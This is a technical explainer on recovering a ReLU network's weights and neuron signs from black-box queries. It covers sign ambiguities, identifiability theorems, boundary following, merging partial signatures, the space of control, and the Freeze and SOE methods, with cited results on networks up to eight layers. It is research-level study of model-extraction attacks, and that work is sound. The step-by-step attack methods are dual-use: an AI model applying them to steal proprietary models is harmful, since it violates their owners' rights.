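- both reversed: (−2, −4).

The measured gradient is (3, −3), so only the original combination fits. This test uses the same kind of finite difference as before. It succeeds because the attacker knows that only P and Q contribute to the gradient.

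Measuring at more critical points of the same neuron does not settle its sign if the attacker knows nothing about the gradients there. Reversing w changes the inactive-side gradient at each point by that point's value of c·w, and if these gradients can take any value, the reversed neuron fits every measurement. To recover the sign from many points, a method needs an assumption that relates their gradients or limits how they vary.

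### What a wrong sign costs

With P's sign reversed, the copied neuron outputs 2 at (0, 0), where the true neuron outputs 0. At (3, 0) it outputs 0 instead of 1. These wrong values then enter the equations for the next layer's weights.

Neuron R from the earlier three-neuron example has a weight of 1 on each of the outputs of P and Q, and a bias of −3. Two of its critical points are (1.5, 1) and (1.2, 1.6). At these points P and Q output (1.5, 1.5) and (2.4, 0.6), and both pairs add up to 3, which cancels the bias. With the wrong sign for P, the attacker computes (0, 1.5) and (0, 0.6) instead. No neuron with a nonzero weight on Q has the value zero at both of these.

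A contradiction of this kind lets the attacker reject a wrong choice of signs. But the test needs the outputs of the whole layer, so one wrong sign can spoil it even if all the others are right. If the attacker cannot decide the signs separately, a layer of d neurons leaves 2ᵈ combinations to try, or about a million for twenty neurons. The image-recognition network that Canales-Martínez and colleagues attacked has layers of 256 neurons, each with 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 10⁷⁷, possible combinations.

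In Carlini and colleagues' general method from 2020, the replies to a linear number of queries contained enough information to determine the signs, but extracting it took an exponential amount of computation. According to Canales-Martínez and colleagues, this is why the attack worked only on networks with at most a few tens of neurons in each layer after the first.

### Signs that no query can settle

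Some networks leave signs open even to an attacker with unlimited queries and computation. Consider a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons have the values zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ before the ReLU and the outgoing weights cᵢ. Reversing every neuron in a set J changes the output by

Σ cᵢ·[ReLU(zᵢ) − ReLU(−zᵢ)] = (Σ cᵢwᵢ)·x + Σ cᵢbᵢ,

where the sums run over J. If Σ cᵢwᵢ is zero, the only change is a constant, which the output bias can absorb. The two networks then compute the same function with different neuron signs.

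The simplest example is a tent-shaped function of one variable:

ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1).

It is zero up to −1, rises to 1 at x = 0, falls back to zero at x = 1 and stays there. The weights multiplied by their output coefficients are 1, −2 and 1, which add up to zero. Reversing all three neurons gives

ReLU(−x − 1) − 2·ReLU(−x) + ReLU(1 − x),

which is the same function. At x = 0.5, for example, the first formula gives 1.5 − 1 + 0 and the second gives 0 − 0 + 0.5. Here even the constant is zero. Reversing only one or two of the neurons does change the slope, so of the eight combinations of signs, exactly two are correct. The attacker can learn that the three neurons all face the same way, but not which way.

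The weight vectors do not have to be parallel. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, gives the two-input function

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6.

The weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero, so reversing all three neurons and changing the output bias from −6 to −10 leaves the function the same. At the origin, for example, the original network gives 0 + 0 + 0 − 6 and the altered one gives 2 + 1 + 1 − 10, both equal to −6. Ramakrishnan chose this network because it meets the conditions of a lemma in earlier work. The lemma rules out any such alternative, so it is false as stated.

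Ramakrishnan also proves that the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z accounts for every case in which two one-hidden-layer networks compute the same function, apart from reordering, rescaling, and obvious simplifications such as merging duplicate neurons. The proof uses the difference between the two networks. If this difference is zero everywhere, every kink in the first network must cancel against a kink in the second at the same place. The networks must therefore have neurons on the same hyperplanes with matching coefficients, and only the directions the neurons face can differ.

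Such cancellations are rare. For a given set of neurons, Σ cᵢwᵢ = 0 is one equation per input coordinate, and there are finitely many sets. If the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, the probability that any of these sums vanishes is zero. Consistent with this, Ramakrishnan's main theorem is that networks with no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling are dense, so there is one arbitrarily close to any given network. Any uniqueness theorem must still include the exception in its statement. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, credits Petzka and colleagues with a proof that extra symmetries occur only if two neurons have the same critical hyperplane. This summary is too strong, because the three neurons in the tent switch at three different points.

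In practice, a sum close to zero can also make the signs hard to determine. If the tent's middle coefficient were −2.001, reversing all three neurons would change the output by 0.001·x. An attacker with 64-bit replies would notice this easily, but one with replies rounded to two decimals would mostly miss it for inputs near the tent.

### Learning the function without the signs

Chen and colleagues' regression method for one hidden layer avoids the sign problem by subtracting each pair of gradients in both orders, so every candidate neuron (w, b) comes with its reverse (−w, −b). For m intervals on the search line, this gives m(m − 1) candidates.

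They then query the network at random Gaussian inputs and fit the outputs by least squares. The quantities in the fit are the outputs of all the candidate neurons, the coordinates of x, and a constant. The last two supply an affine function, which is exactly what separates a neuron from its reverse. In the running example, one exact fit is

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·ReLU(−x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 1) + 2x₁ + 4x₂ − 4.

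P has the wrong sign here, and the linear terms compensate for it. The regression may return this solution, the original one, or a mixture of the two, since all of them compute f. The result is still a one-hidden-layer network, because two extra neurons can produce any affine function ℓ as ReLU(ℓ) − ReLU(−ℓ).

The same identity helps when neurons have hyperplanes too close together to separate. Chen and colleagues show that such a group behaves almost like two neurons facing opposite ways, or like an affine function if the neurons' effects nearly cancel. This lets them approximate the group's output without finding out how many neurons it contains or which way each one faces.

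This works because the network's output is a linear combination of the hidden neurons' outputs, which least squares can fit. With a second hidden layer, another ReLU comes between the first layer's neurons and the output, so the fit is no longer linear.

### Identifiability with more than one hidden layer

Researchers call a network's parameters identifiable if every other setting that computes the same function differs only by reordering the neurons and rescaling their weights by positive factors. If the parameters are identifiable, the function determines each neuron's sign, although finding the signs may take a lot of work.

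Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set of identifiable parameters. An open set has positive volume, so random weights fall into it with nonzero probability. They say Phuong and Lampert's earlier theorem covered only networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it, and compared them only with other generic networks, meaning networks without exceptional coincidences among their weights. The "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to architectures, not to parameter settings of a given architecture. They also construct open sets of networks that are not identifiable even though no neuron can be removed.

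Their analysis also shows where Rolnick and Körding's reconstruction leaves signs open. Under suitable conditions on how the boundaries cross, it determines every hidden layer up to reordering and rescaling except the last, where each neuron's sign remains undecided. No later hidden layer is available there to reveal the orientation. Reversing a set J of neurons in the last hidden layer can go unnoticed only if the product

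W_{L+1}·D_J·W_L·D_{L−1}·…·D₁·W₁

is zero in the relevant linear regions, where L is the number of hidden layers and D_J keeps only the neurons in J. With one hidden layer, this is the condition Σ cᵢwᵢ = 0 again. Grillo and Montúfar's definition of generic weights excludes such cancellations, so under the same conditions on the boundaries the last layer's signs are determined too, at least among generic networks.

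However, deeper networks can have undetermined signs without any exact cancellation. A layer after the first receives only outputs of ReLUs, which are never negative. If all of a neuron's weights and its bias are positive, it is then always active and acts as a linear function. Such a neuron can compensate for the reversal of another. For an input y ≥ 0,

ReLU(y − 1) + 2·ReLU(y) = ReLU(1 − y) + 3·ReLU(y) − 1.

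The two sides differ when y is negative, but no query can produce a negative y if y is the output of an earlier ReLU. Changing the weights slightly does not remove the ambiguity, because the always-active neuron can be adjusted to match the new values.

In *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) work out when always-active neurons can hide a reversed sign in networks with two hidden layers, the first no wider than the input. If the weights are generic and no neurons are superfluous, the second layer's signs are determined when its always-active neurons number fewer than either the layer's inputs or the network's outputs. With one output and one always-active neuron, a reversal is possible exactly when the slopes that this neuron then has to supply all have the same sign. With ten outputs and at least ten inputs to the layer, hiding a reversal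 would take at least ten always-active neurons. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-active neurons in their networks right after random initialization but never after training, which suggests that hidden reversals of this kind are uncommon in trained networks like the ones they attacked.

A second mechanism hides part of the first layer. If the second layer consists of one neuron, it may have a positive weight on one first-layer neuron, negative weights on all the others, and a negative bias. For example,

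ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂) − 1) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(−x₂) − 1).

The outer ReLU gives zero on both sides unless x₁ is greater than both 0 and x₂. In that region, both inner expressions equal x₁ − ReLU(x₂) − 1. The neuron with the value x₂ has changed sign, and the other first-layer neuron compensates by changing from x₁ to x₁ − x₂. The attacker cannot tell the two networks apart because the second layer is inactive wherever that other neuron switches, so that neuron's critical line never shows up in the output. With n neurons in the first layer, 2ⁿ⁻¹ sign patterns give the same function. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that a second neuron in the second layer rules out these reversals for generic weights, although the hidden line can still shift without changing the output.

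They also estimate what share of parameters is identifiable when parameters are drawn uniformly from a ball. With two neurons in each of the two hidden layers, the share is between 37.5% and about 77%. With ten in each, it is between about 99.0% and 99.5%. The remainder includes networks with other ambiguities, such as permanently inactive neurons whose weights have no effect, so only part of it has undetermined signs. These figures are for random weights and may not hold after training.

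For still deeper networks there is no comparably simple description. Gegenfurtner and colleagues show that a network with three hidden layers can fail to be identifiable even if each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable by itself. *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (2026) describes symmetries involving several layers at once that no sequence of single-layer changes can produce.

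## Switching boundaries of deeper layers

A first-layer neuron has a flat activation boundary, while the boundary of a later neuron bends. The position of each bend shows which of two neurons comes first in the network, and the angle of the bend depends on the weights that connect them.

### Why boundaries bend

A second-layer neuron's value before the ReLU depends on the network's input in the same way as the output of a one-hidden-layer network. Its gradient is therefore the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active first-layer neurons, where aⱼ is now the second-layer neuron's weight on neuron j. The second-layer neuron's switching boundary is perpendicular to this gradient. Where the boundary crosses neuron j's hyperplane, aⱼwⱼ enters or leaves the sum, so the gradient and the boundary both change direction. The boundary has no gap there because neuron j's output is zero at the crossing.

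A neuron affects only the layers after it. In the running example, the lines of P and Q cross at (0, 1) and both stay straight, because neither neuron receives the other's output. At (2, 0), R's boundary meets P's line, and only R's boundary bends.

Hanin and Rolnick observed that a boundary can bend only where it meets the boundary of an earlier neuron. Rolnick and Körding proved that it bends at every such meeting, except in a set of networks with probability zero. An attacker can therefore compare the layers of two neurons wherever their boundaries cross. If one boundary bends, its neuron is in the later layer, and if neither bends, the neurons are in the same layer. Both can bend only if a third boundary passes through the same point, which is vanishingly unlikely. With enough crossings, the attacker can work out the order of the layers and the number of neurons in each.

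The bends in R's boundary also determine R's weights on P and Q. On the middle piece, where P and Q are both active, the boundary is perpendicular to (2, 1). Beyond Q's line, where only P is active, it is perpendicular to (1, 2). The attacker can measure these vectors only up to a factor, so it looks for a multiple of (1, 2) that differs from (2, 1) by a multiple of Q's weights, (1, −1). The only solution is (2, 1) − (1, 2) = (1, −1), so R's weight on Q is 1. At the other bend, where P switches off, (2, 1) − (1, −1) = (1, 2), so R's weight on P is also 1. The two weights are on the same scale because both calculations use the same vector for the middle piece.

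The same measurements determine the signs of P and Q. If the attacker had Q's sign reversed, they would think Q was inactive on the middle piece. The vector perpendicular to R's boundary there would then have to be a multiple of P's weights, (1, 2), but it is (2, 1). Rolnick and Körding use such contradictions to determine the signs of one layer while recovering the weights of the next.

### Following a boundary across a bend

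To measure the bends, the attacker has to follow a boundary from one linear region into another. Suppose it has recovered every layer before layer k, except for the signs of layer k − 1. It also has a leftover critical point that fits none of the recovered neurons, and it has fitted a flat piece of boundary around this point. Rolnick and Körding then proceed as follows:

1. Choose a direction along the flat piece.
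2. Calculate where this direction first meets the boundary of a recovered neuron.
3. Query the network there to check whether the unknown neuron's boundary really reaches that point.
4. If it does, step just past the crossing, fit the new flat piece, and record which neuron's boundary was crossed.

The second step needs no queries. Within the current region, the attacker knows the state of every earlier neuron that matters, so it can write a linear equation for each recovered boundary and find the nearest boundary. It does not need the missing signs, because flipping a neuron's sign does not move its boundary.

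From the point (1.5, 1) on R's boundary, the direction (−1, 2) meets Q's line at (1, 2). The network has a kink there, so the attacker crosses Q's line and fits the next piece. If the attacker had not yet found Q, it would expect the boundary to continue straight past (1, 2) but would find no kink further along that line. The missing kink means that an unknown neuron bent the boundary, so the neuron under study belongs to a layer after k. The attacker then sets the point aside for later.

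The attacker repeats these steps until the boundary has crossed the boundaries of all neurons in layer k − 1. It can pick directions at random, but Rolnick and Körding found it somewhat faster to aim for a boundary not yet crossed. Depending on how the boundaries are arranged, the number of queries may grow only linearly with the number of parameters, since one crossing is enough to determine a weight.

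Rolnick and Körding's proof assumes that each boundary is connected, and that the boundaries of any two neurons with a weight between them meet. The second assumption fails if, for instance, a neuron is always inactive when an earlier one is active, because their boundaries then never cross. In that case the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no method could recover it. In their experiments, they recovered second layers behind a first layer of ten neurons. They sometimes failed to recover a small fraction of the weights, but the others were still accurate.

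### Signatures after peeling off a layer

An attacker who knows the first k − 1 layers cannot, in general, treat their outputs as a new input space and apply the first-layer method again. Rolnick and Körding explain that this would require finding a network input that produces any chosen set of values at layer k, and ReLU networks are hard to invert.

Carlini and colleagues' attack needs only small changes at the layer's input, which the attacker can calculate. Near a critical point, the recovered layers act as one known matrix,

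M = Dₖ₋₁Wₖ₋₁ … D₁W₁,

so a small step Δ of the network's input changes the layer's input by MΔ. If the switching neuron has weights a, its value before the ReLU changes by a·MΔ. The two-sided difference from the earlier sections is then proportional to |a·MΔ|, and the factor is the same for every direction. The attacker measures this quantity for many directions and finds the relative signs with combined steps, as in the first layer. This leaves a system of linear equations for a.

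In deeper layers, the attacker usually cannot isolate a single weight as it can in the first layer, because changing the network's input changes several of the layer's inputs at once. The attacker therefore picks random directions and solves the resulting equations together.

R's critical point (1.5, 1) shows the calculation. Both P and Q are active there, so a unit step along x₁ changes their outputs by (1, 1), and a unit step along x₂ changes them by (2, −1). The two-sided differences for these directions are in the ratio 2 to 1, and the combined step gives their sum, so both changes in R's value have the same sign. Setting the first change to 1 gives

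a_P + a_Q = 1 and 2a_P − a_Q = 1/2.

The solution is a_P = a_Q = 1/2. P and Q each output 1.5 at the critical point, so the bias is −1.5. These weights and this bias are half of R's true parameters, (1, 1) and −3.

### Merging partial signatures

At the critical point (0, 2.5) on R's boundary, only P is active. No small step from there changes Q's output, so R's weight on Q is missing from every equation. The attacker obtains a partial signature with an entry for P and a gap for Q. At (1, −1), only Q is active, so the partial signature has an entry for Q and a gap for P.

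The attacker fills the gaps by combining partial signatures from several critical points of the same neuron. Suppose the previous layer has five neurons, and two critical points give (2, 6, ?, 4, ?) and (1, 3, ?, ?, 5). The second vector is half the first in the two entries they share, so doubling it and merging gives (2, 6, ?, 4, 10). The merged vector has four known entries even if those four earlier neurons are never active at the same time.

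The attacker can also use the shared entries to test whether two critical points belong to the same neuron, because critical points of different neurons would almost never give the same ratio. This test needs at least two shared entries, since rescaling can always make a single entry match. The two partial signatures of R share no entries, so the attacker can relate them only through a point on the middle piece.

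Carlini and colleagues accepted a merged signature as a neuron of the current layer once it combined more than two critical points. If the signature still had missing entries, they followed the neuron's boundary across the boundaries of earlier layers to reach regions where the neurons corresponding to those entries were active.

### The space of control

Canales-Martínez and colleagues define the space of control at a layer as the set of all small changes to the layer's input that can be produced by small changes to the network's input. In the notation above, this is the set of all vectors MΔ. Its dimension is the rank of M, which is the number of independent directions in which the attacker can move the layer's input.

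An inactive neuron turns one row of M into zeros, which can lower the rank, and multiplying by further matrices cannot raise the rank again. At (0, 2.5), for example, the attacker can change only P's output. If a hundred second-layer neurons were active there, their outputs would all change in fixed proportion to P's, and the third layer's input could move only along a line. This limit applies within one linear region. At another critical point, different neurons are active and the attacker can reach other directions.

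The rank tends to fall early and then level off, even if half of the neurons in every layer are inactive. Canales-Martínez and colleagues point out that the weights of each layer rotate the space of control before the next ReLUs act on it. In a network with 256 neurons per layer, a 128-dimensional space in general position usually keeps its full dimension when about 128 of the 256 coordinates survive. If the rank halved in every layer instead, only two dimensions would be left at the input of the eighth layer. The rank therefore typically equals the smallest number of active neurons in any earlier layer, although it can be lower.

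They illustrate this with the average number of active neurons and the average rank measured for each layer of their CIFAR-10 network, an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. Liu and colleagues later encountered this limit on the same network. In some of the deeper layers, the chosen point gave fewer independent equations than the layer under attack had active neurons.

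Access to several outputs makes the measurements more accurate, since Abad and colleagues' rank-one fit also works in deeper layers, where it estimates a multiplied by M instead of the weights themselves. A second output can also reveal a kink that the first misses because the neuron's coefficient for the first output is zero. The attacker must still solve for a, however, and more outputs do not enlarge the space of control, because M depends only on the layers before the neuron. Directions outside that space therefore remain undetermined.

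### Why earlier attacks stopped at three layers

The deepest network that Carlini and colleagues attacked in 2020 had three hidden layers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported results for eight, but their experiments assumed the signatures were already known. In 2024, Foerster and colleagues attacked the signatures of a digit-recognition network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons. According to Liu and colleagues, the attack recovered 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer and none in the eighth after 36 hours of computation, even though it started from correct earlier layers. One attack using class labels reached a fourth layer, but that layer was so much narrower than the earlier ones that the usual difficulties did not arise.

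Liu and colleagues, whose paper later appeared at Eurocrypt 2026, traced the failure to two problems in recovering signatures. Like Carlini and colleagues, they worked with raw outputs and a known architecture.

The first problem is that the rank of M may be too low. To determine all the weights that matter at a critical point, the rank must equal the number of active neurons in the previous layer. If a layer further back has fewer active neurons, the rank is too low and the equations have many solutions. The old attack took one of these as the signature. The problem becomes more likely with depth, because each additional layer may have too few active neurons.

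In a rough model where each layer has eight neurons and each neuron is independently active half the time, the third layer has no more active neurons than either of the first two in about 44% of cases. Liu and colleagues attacked the fourth layer of a trained digit-recognition network of this width and found a unique solution at only about 6% of that layer's critical points.

Liu and colleagues solved the problem by keeping all the solutions at each critical point and looking for a signature that two points share. Suppose three earlier neurons are active at both points, and each point leaves one free direction besides the unknown scale. Each point's possible signatures then form a plane through the origin. Two such planes in three-dimensional space always share a line, so the points would seem to match even if they belonged to different neurons. With four shared active neurons, two planes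 usually meet only at the origin, so a common line is good evidence that both points belong to one neuron. In general, if the two points leave k and m free directions, the method requires more than 1 + k + m shared active neurons. It made at least 90% of the critical points on the target layer usable in the same digit-recognition network.

### Kinks from later layers

The second problem is that critical points of later neurons can also give matching signatures, as R's did in the attack on the first layer. In an attack on a deeper layer, two critical points of a later neuron can merge if the same neurons are active at both points, in the layer under attack and in every layer between it and the later neuron. This happens often in small networks, because each layer has few possible patterns of active neurons.

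Liu and colleagues first remove individual critical points that belong to later layers. They extend the flat piece of boundary at a critical point until it meets the boundaries of recovered neurons, calculate about 100 of these meeting points, and query the network at each. If the kink is missing at any of them, an unrecovered neuron has bent the boundary, so the critical point belongs to a later layer. Rolnick and Körding's boundary following uses the same reasoning. A critical point that passes the test may still belong to a later layer, because the boundary may bend somewhere the attacker did not look.

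They then remove merged signatures that look suspicious. They drop those with fewer than a tenth as many points as the largest one, and those that merge too often with points already assigned to later layers. They also drop a signature that merges with any such point and is missing at least half of its entries. These rules can discard correct results, because when a later neuron switches where only one neuron in the current layer is active, its critical point gives the active neuron's weights. For example, R's critical points on the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 5 give P's weights. Liu and colleagues found two such neurons in their experiments.

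Wide networks have so many patterns of active neurons that false matches are rare. In a network with sixteen hidden layers of 256 neurons, Liu and colleagues collected 100,000 critical points to attack the fourth layer. Of the 189 merged signatures with more than two points, only three came from other layers, and none of these had more than four points. But the remaining 186 signatures are too few to cover all 256 neurons. Comparing many points also takes a lot of computation. To reduce it, they discarded points whose computed weights varied unusually widely, since a later neuron's weights are sums over many paths through the network. Fourth-layer points made up about 12% of the collection before this filter and up to 26.5% after it. The resulting speedups are estimates because their hardware could not run the full computation.

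### Reaching eight layers

Liu and colleagues also reduced rounding errors. In one second layer, the unknown factors of the recovered neurons ranged from 0.56 to about 162, which made the equations for the third layer sensitive to small errors. Rescaling the columns before solving made the third layer's partial signatures about ten times more precise. This improvement and a new combination of two sign-recovery methods allowed them to run complete attacks on networks with eight hidden layers.

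They measure success only on effective weights, those connecting two neurons that are both active for at least one input in the tested domain. Coverage is the share of inputs on which no missing weight has an effect. The times and query counts below are for signatures only.

| Network | Inputs | Neurons per hidden layer | Layers recovered | Coverage | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
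| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8 | all eight | 73.5% | 2^29.4 | 19 h 18 min |
| Digits | 784 | 8 | all eight | 74.8% | 2^27.4 | 1 h 43 min |
| Digits | 784 | 16 | stopped at the seventh | – | – | – |

On about three quarters of the inputs, the relative output error was at most 3.64·10⁻⁴ for the CIFAR-10 network and 2.96·10⁻⁵ for the smaller digit network. In the wider network, the attack found only 12 of the 16 signatures in the seventh layer, and these were too imprecise for it to continue. The claim of eight layers holds for this network only if the attacker starts each layer with perfect knowledge of the earlier ones. Under that assumption, Liu and colleagues recovered at least 93% of the effective weights in every layer from the fourth onwards.

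The share of weights recovered over a whole network can hide poorer recovery in deeper layers. For the smaller digit network, the overall share was 99.7%, but it was between 85% and 93% from the fifth layer to the eighth. The overall share mostly reflects the first layer, which has 6,272 weights, while the other seven hidden layers have at most 448 in total.

This kind of attack cannot recover some of the missing weights. A neuron's critical points may all lie where some earlier neuron is inactive, even though both neurons are active elsewhere. The weight between them then affects the output but never appears in the equations. In layer-by-layer tests, the smaller digit network had eight such weights. Increasing the number of critical points from 3,000 to 6,000 left all eight missing and raised coverage only from 74.1% to 74.8%. The wider network had none, and its coverage rose from 71.4%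 to 79.5%.

### ReLU and Leaky ReLU

If inactive neurons cause the loss of rank, an activation function that never blocks its input completely should make signatures easier to recover. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extraction meets Distillation* with Leaky ReLU, using a slope of 0.01 for negative values. Each layer's diagonal matrix then has 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal instead of 1 and 0, so multiplying by it cannot lower the rank. The weight matrices can still lower the rank, and repeated factors of 0.01 make the equations more sensitive to rounding.

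The table gives the number of signatures recovered, up to sign, in networks with four hidden layers. The first three classified synthetic data and the last classified CIFAR-10 images.

| Hidden-layer widths | ReLU, all layers | Leaky ReLU, all layers | ReLU, last hidden layer | Leaky ReLU, last hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 20 of 32 | 25 of 32 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 16, 16, 16, 8 | 29 of 56 | 35 of 56 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
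| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 139 of 256 | 226 of 256 | 0 of 64 | 54 of 64 |
| 256, 256, 256, 64 | 499 of 832 | 807 of 832 | 0 of 64 | 58 of 64 |

Repeating the search with eight random seeds confirmed the large difference in the network with four layers of 64 neurons. The search found between 51 and 57 neurons in the last hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. In the smallest network, it found more with ReLU, averaging 4.875 neurons compared with 3.25 for Leaky ReLU.

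The method is meant for an attacker who sees only class labels, but in these attacks Biswas and colleagues gave it privileged access to the victim network, including its gradients, its hidden activations and the true weights of earlier layers. When they removed only the help in detecting decision boundaries, the count in the network with four layers of 64 neurons fell from 142 to 24 for ReLU and from 231 to 88 for Leaky ReLU.

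The comparison also used different acceptance rules. For ReLU, the program accepted a signature only if the equations had a numerically unique solution. For Leaky ReLU, Biswas and colleagues relaxed this test and kept candidates that agreed well enough with the true weights. The gain may therefore come partly from the looser rule, and the two networks in each pair also had different trained weights. In the three synthetic ReLU networks, 0, 1 and 2 third-layer neurons stayed inactive on more than 200,000 test inputs. The attack recovered last-layer neurons only in the network with 0 inactive neurons, which does fit the rank explanation.

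## Recovering signs exactly where the layer's input can be steered

The ambiguity proof applies only when, as far as the attacker knows, the gradient on the inactive side could be any vector. An attacker who has the signatures of a whole layer can rule out some vectors, because this gradient must be a combination of the other active neurons' weight vectors. Of the two gradients next to (2, 0) in the running example, only (3, −3) is a multiple of Q's signature, (1, −1), so P must be inactive on that side. Queries in one small neighbourhood can therefore determine signs if the attacker can move the layer's input in enough independent directions.

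### Moving one neuron at a time

Carlini and colleagues turned their observation about moving a single neuron into a sign test, which Canales-Martínez and colleagues later named Freeze. The attacker picks an input change that moves one neuron's value and leaves the others in the layer fixed, then checks on which side of the critical point the output stays constant. The neuron is inactive on that side, so its ReLU blocks the change.

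To test P at (2, 0), the attacker needs a step perpendicular to Q's signature, such as (0.1, 0.1), which changes P's value by 0.3 and leaves Q's unchanged. The output rises from 9 to 9.6 with this step and stays at 9 with the opposite step, (−0.1, −0.1), so P is active at (2.1, 0.1). The signature (1, 2) with bias −2 has the value 0.3 at that point, so its sign is right. If the attacker had written down (−1, −2) with bias 2, the value would be −0.3, and the attacker would have to reverse the signature.

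For a layer with d neurons, let Â be the matrix that has the d signatures as its rows, and let M be the matrix of the recovered earlier layers, as before. To move only neuron k, the attacker solves

ÂMΔ = eₖ,

where eₖ has a 1 in position k and zeros elsewhere. For the first layer, M is the identity matrix. Wrong signs in the other rows do no harm, since a neuron whose value does not change under one sign does not change under the other either.

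In the first layer, the step does not have to be short. From (2, 0), a change of (−10, −10) leads to (−8, −10), where P is −30 and Q is still 3, so the output is still 9. A long step makes the test less sensitive to rounding than a finite difference over a tiny step. In deeper layers, the step must stay within the region where M is valid.

Freeze needs the signature of every neuron in the layer. Suppose the attacker has found P but not Q, and moves P by stepping along (0.1, 0.2). Q changes as well, so the output goes from 9 to 9.7 after this step and to 9.3 after the opposite one. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* uses this failure to count neurons. The attacker first guesses that the layer has one neuron, then raises the guess by one at a time. Neither step leaves the output unchanged until the guess is correct, when exactly one of them does.

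### Solving for the whole layer

Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the separate tests with one system of equations and called the method SOE. Near any input x, a small change Δ alters the values of the layer's neurons by y = ÂMΔ, which the attacker can compute. It alters the output by an amount z, which the attacker measures. The two are related by

c·y = z,

where the vector c contains each neuron's output coefficient, with a zero for every inactive neuron. The attacker does not know c, but each new direction Δ gives another equation for it. With d independent equations, the attacker can solve for c and see which neurons are inactive at x.

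At (0, 0) in the running example, a step of 0.1 along x₁ changes the values of P and Q by 0.1 each and the output by 0.3. A step of 0.1 along x₂ changes the values by 0.2 and −0.1 and the output by −0.3. The equations are

c_P + c_Q = 3 and 2c_P − c_Q = −3,

so c_P = 0 and c_Q = 3. This is the same as writing the gradient as a combination of the signatures:

(3, −3) = 0·(1, 2) + 3·(1, −1).

P is inactive at the origin and Q is active. Their signatures have the values −2 and 1 there, so both signs are right.

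The unknown factors in the signatures do not affect which coefficients are zero. If the attacker had recorded Q as (−2, 2) with bias −2, its coefficient would be −1.5 instead of 3. The nonzero coefficient would still show that Q is active, but the recorded value at the origin would be −2. Since an active neuron must have a positive value, the attacker would know to reverse the recorded signs. The coefficient's minus sign alone would not show this, because a negative outgoing weight could also cause it.

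Freeze amounts to choosing the directions so that each equation contains only one unknown. SOE can use random directions and separates the unknowns by solving the equations together. SOE also works at ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not have to start from a critical point.

A coefficient can also be zero because a later neuron is inactive. If P and Q feed only into neuron R, which is inactive at the origin, the network's output is constant there, so both coefficients are zero even though Q is active. An attacker can avoid this by choosing an input where the network's gradient is not zero. In a fully connected network, a nonzero gradient means that at least one active neuron in the next layer affects the output. That neuron has a weight on every neuron in the layer under attack, so an active neuron's coefficient could be zero only if its contributions happened to cancel or its weight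 was zero.

### The rank condition

The vector c has d unknown entries, so the attacker needs d independent equations. Every y it can produce is Â times a vector in the space of control, the set of small changes it can make at the layer's input. Multiplying by Â cannot raise the dimension, so the space of control must have at least as many dimensions as the layer has neurons. That many dimensions are also enough, unless the signatures happen to be linearly dependent when restricted to this space.

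To see the condition fail, add a third neuron T to the first layer, with signature (2, 1), and suppose that it is inactive at the origin. The gradient there is still (3, −3), but because (2, 1) = (1, 2) + (1, −1), it now has infinitely many decompositions:

(3, −3) = −t·(1, 2) + (3 − t)·(1, −1) + t·(2, 1), for every number t.

With t = 0, only Q is active, which is correct. With t = 3, Q is inactive and the other two neurons are active. More queries around the origin give the same gradient. Freeze also fails, because a step that leaves Q and T fixed would have to be perpendicular to both (1, −1) and (2, 1), and no nonzero step in the plane is.

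In this small network, the attacker could reject t = 3 by measuring P's output coefficient at a kink, which is 2, not −3. Before the last hidden layer, though, output coefficients vary between regions, so a measurement at a kink elsewhere is not enough to decide whether to reject a candidate value.

Liu and colleagues instead require the rank of M to be at least the rank of the layer's weight matrix. The two conditions agree if the layer's weight vectors are linearly independent. They disagree on the example with T, where the weight matrix and M both have rank 2, so their weaker condition holds even though there are three unknowns and only two independent equations.

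A system with more than one solution may still determine some of its unknowns. If one neuron's signature, restricted to the available directions, is not a linear combination of the others', its coefficient is the same in every solution. The attacker can then find that neuron's sign without determining the rest.

### Contracting and expanding layers

In the first layer, the space of control is the whole input space, so the condition is that the layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs. An expanding layer, one with more neurons than inputs, always fails this condition. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that almost all interesting networks have at least one such layer.

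For deeper layers, they required a network to be "sufficiently contractive", meaning that every vector of small enough values at the layer has a network input that produces it. The widths must never increase from one layer to the next, but this is not enough, because a ReLU cannot output negative numbers. Suppose that two second-layer neurons have the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) on the outputs of P and Q, with no biases. To give them the values −0.1 and 0, P and Q would each have to output −0.05. The attacker can check the requirement without queries by using the recovered layers to search for a suitable input.

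SOE needs less than this because the attacker only has to make small changes around one chosen input. At (2, 1), P and Q both output 2, so the attacker can raise or lower either one a little. The space of control there has two dimensions, which is enough for the two second-layer neurons.

The same choice of input works for the second layer of any network whose first two hidden layers do not expand. At this stage the attacker has fully recovered the first layer. If that layer's weight vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can solve W₁x + b₁ = h for any h with positive entries and so find an input at which every first-layer neuron is active. The space of control then has as many dimensions as the first layer has neurons.

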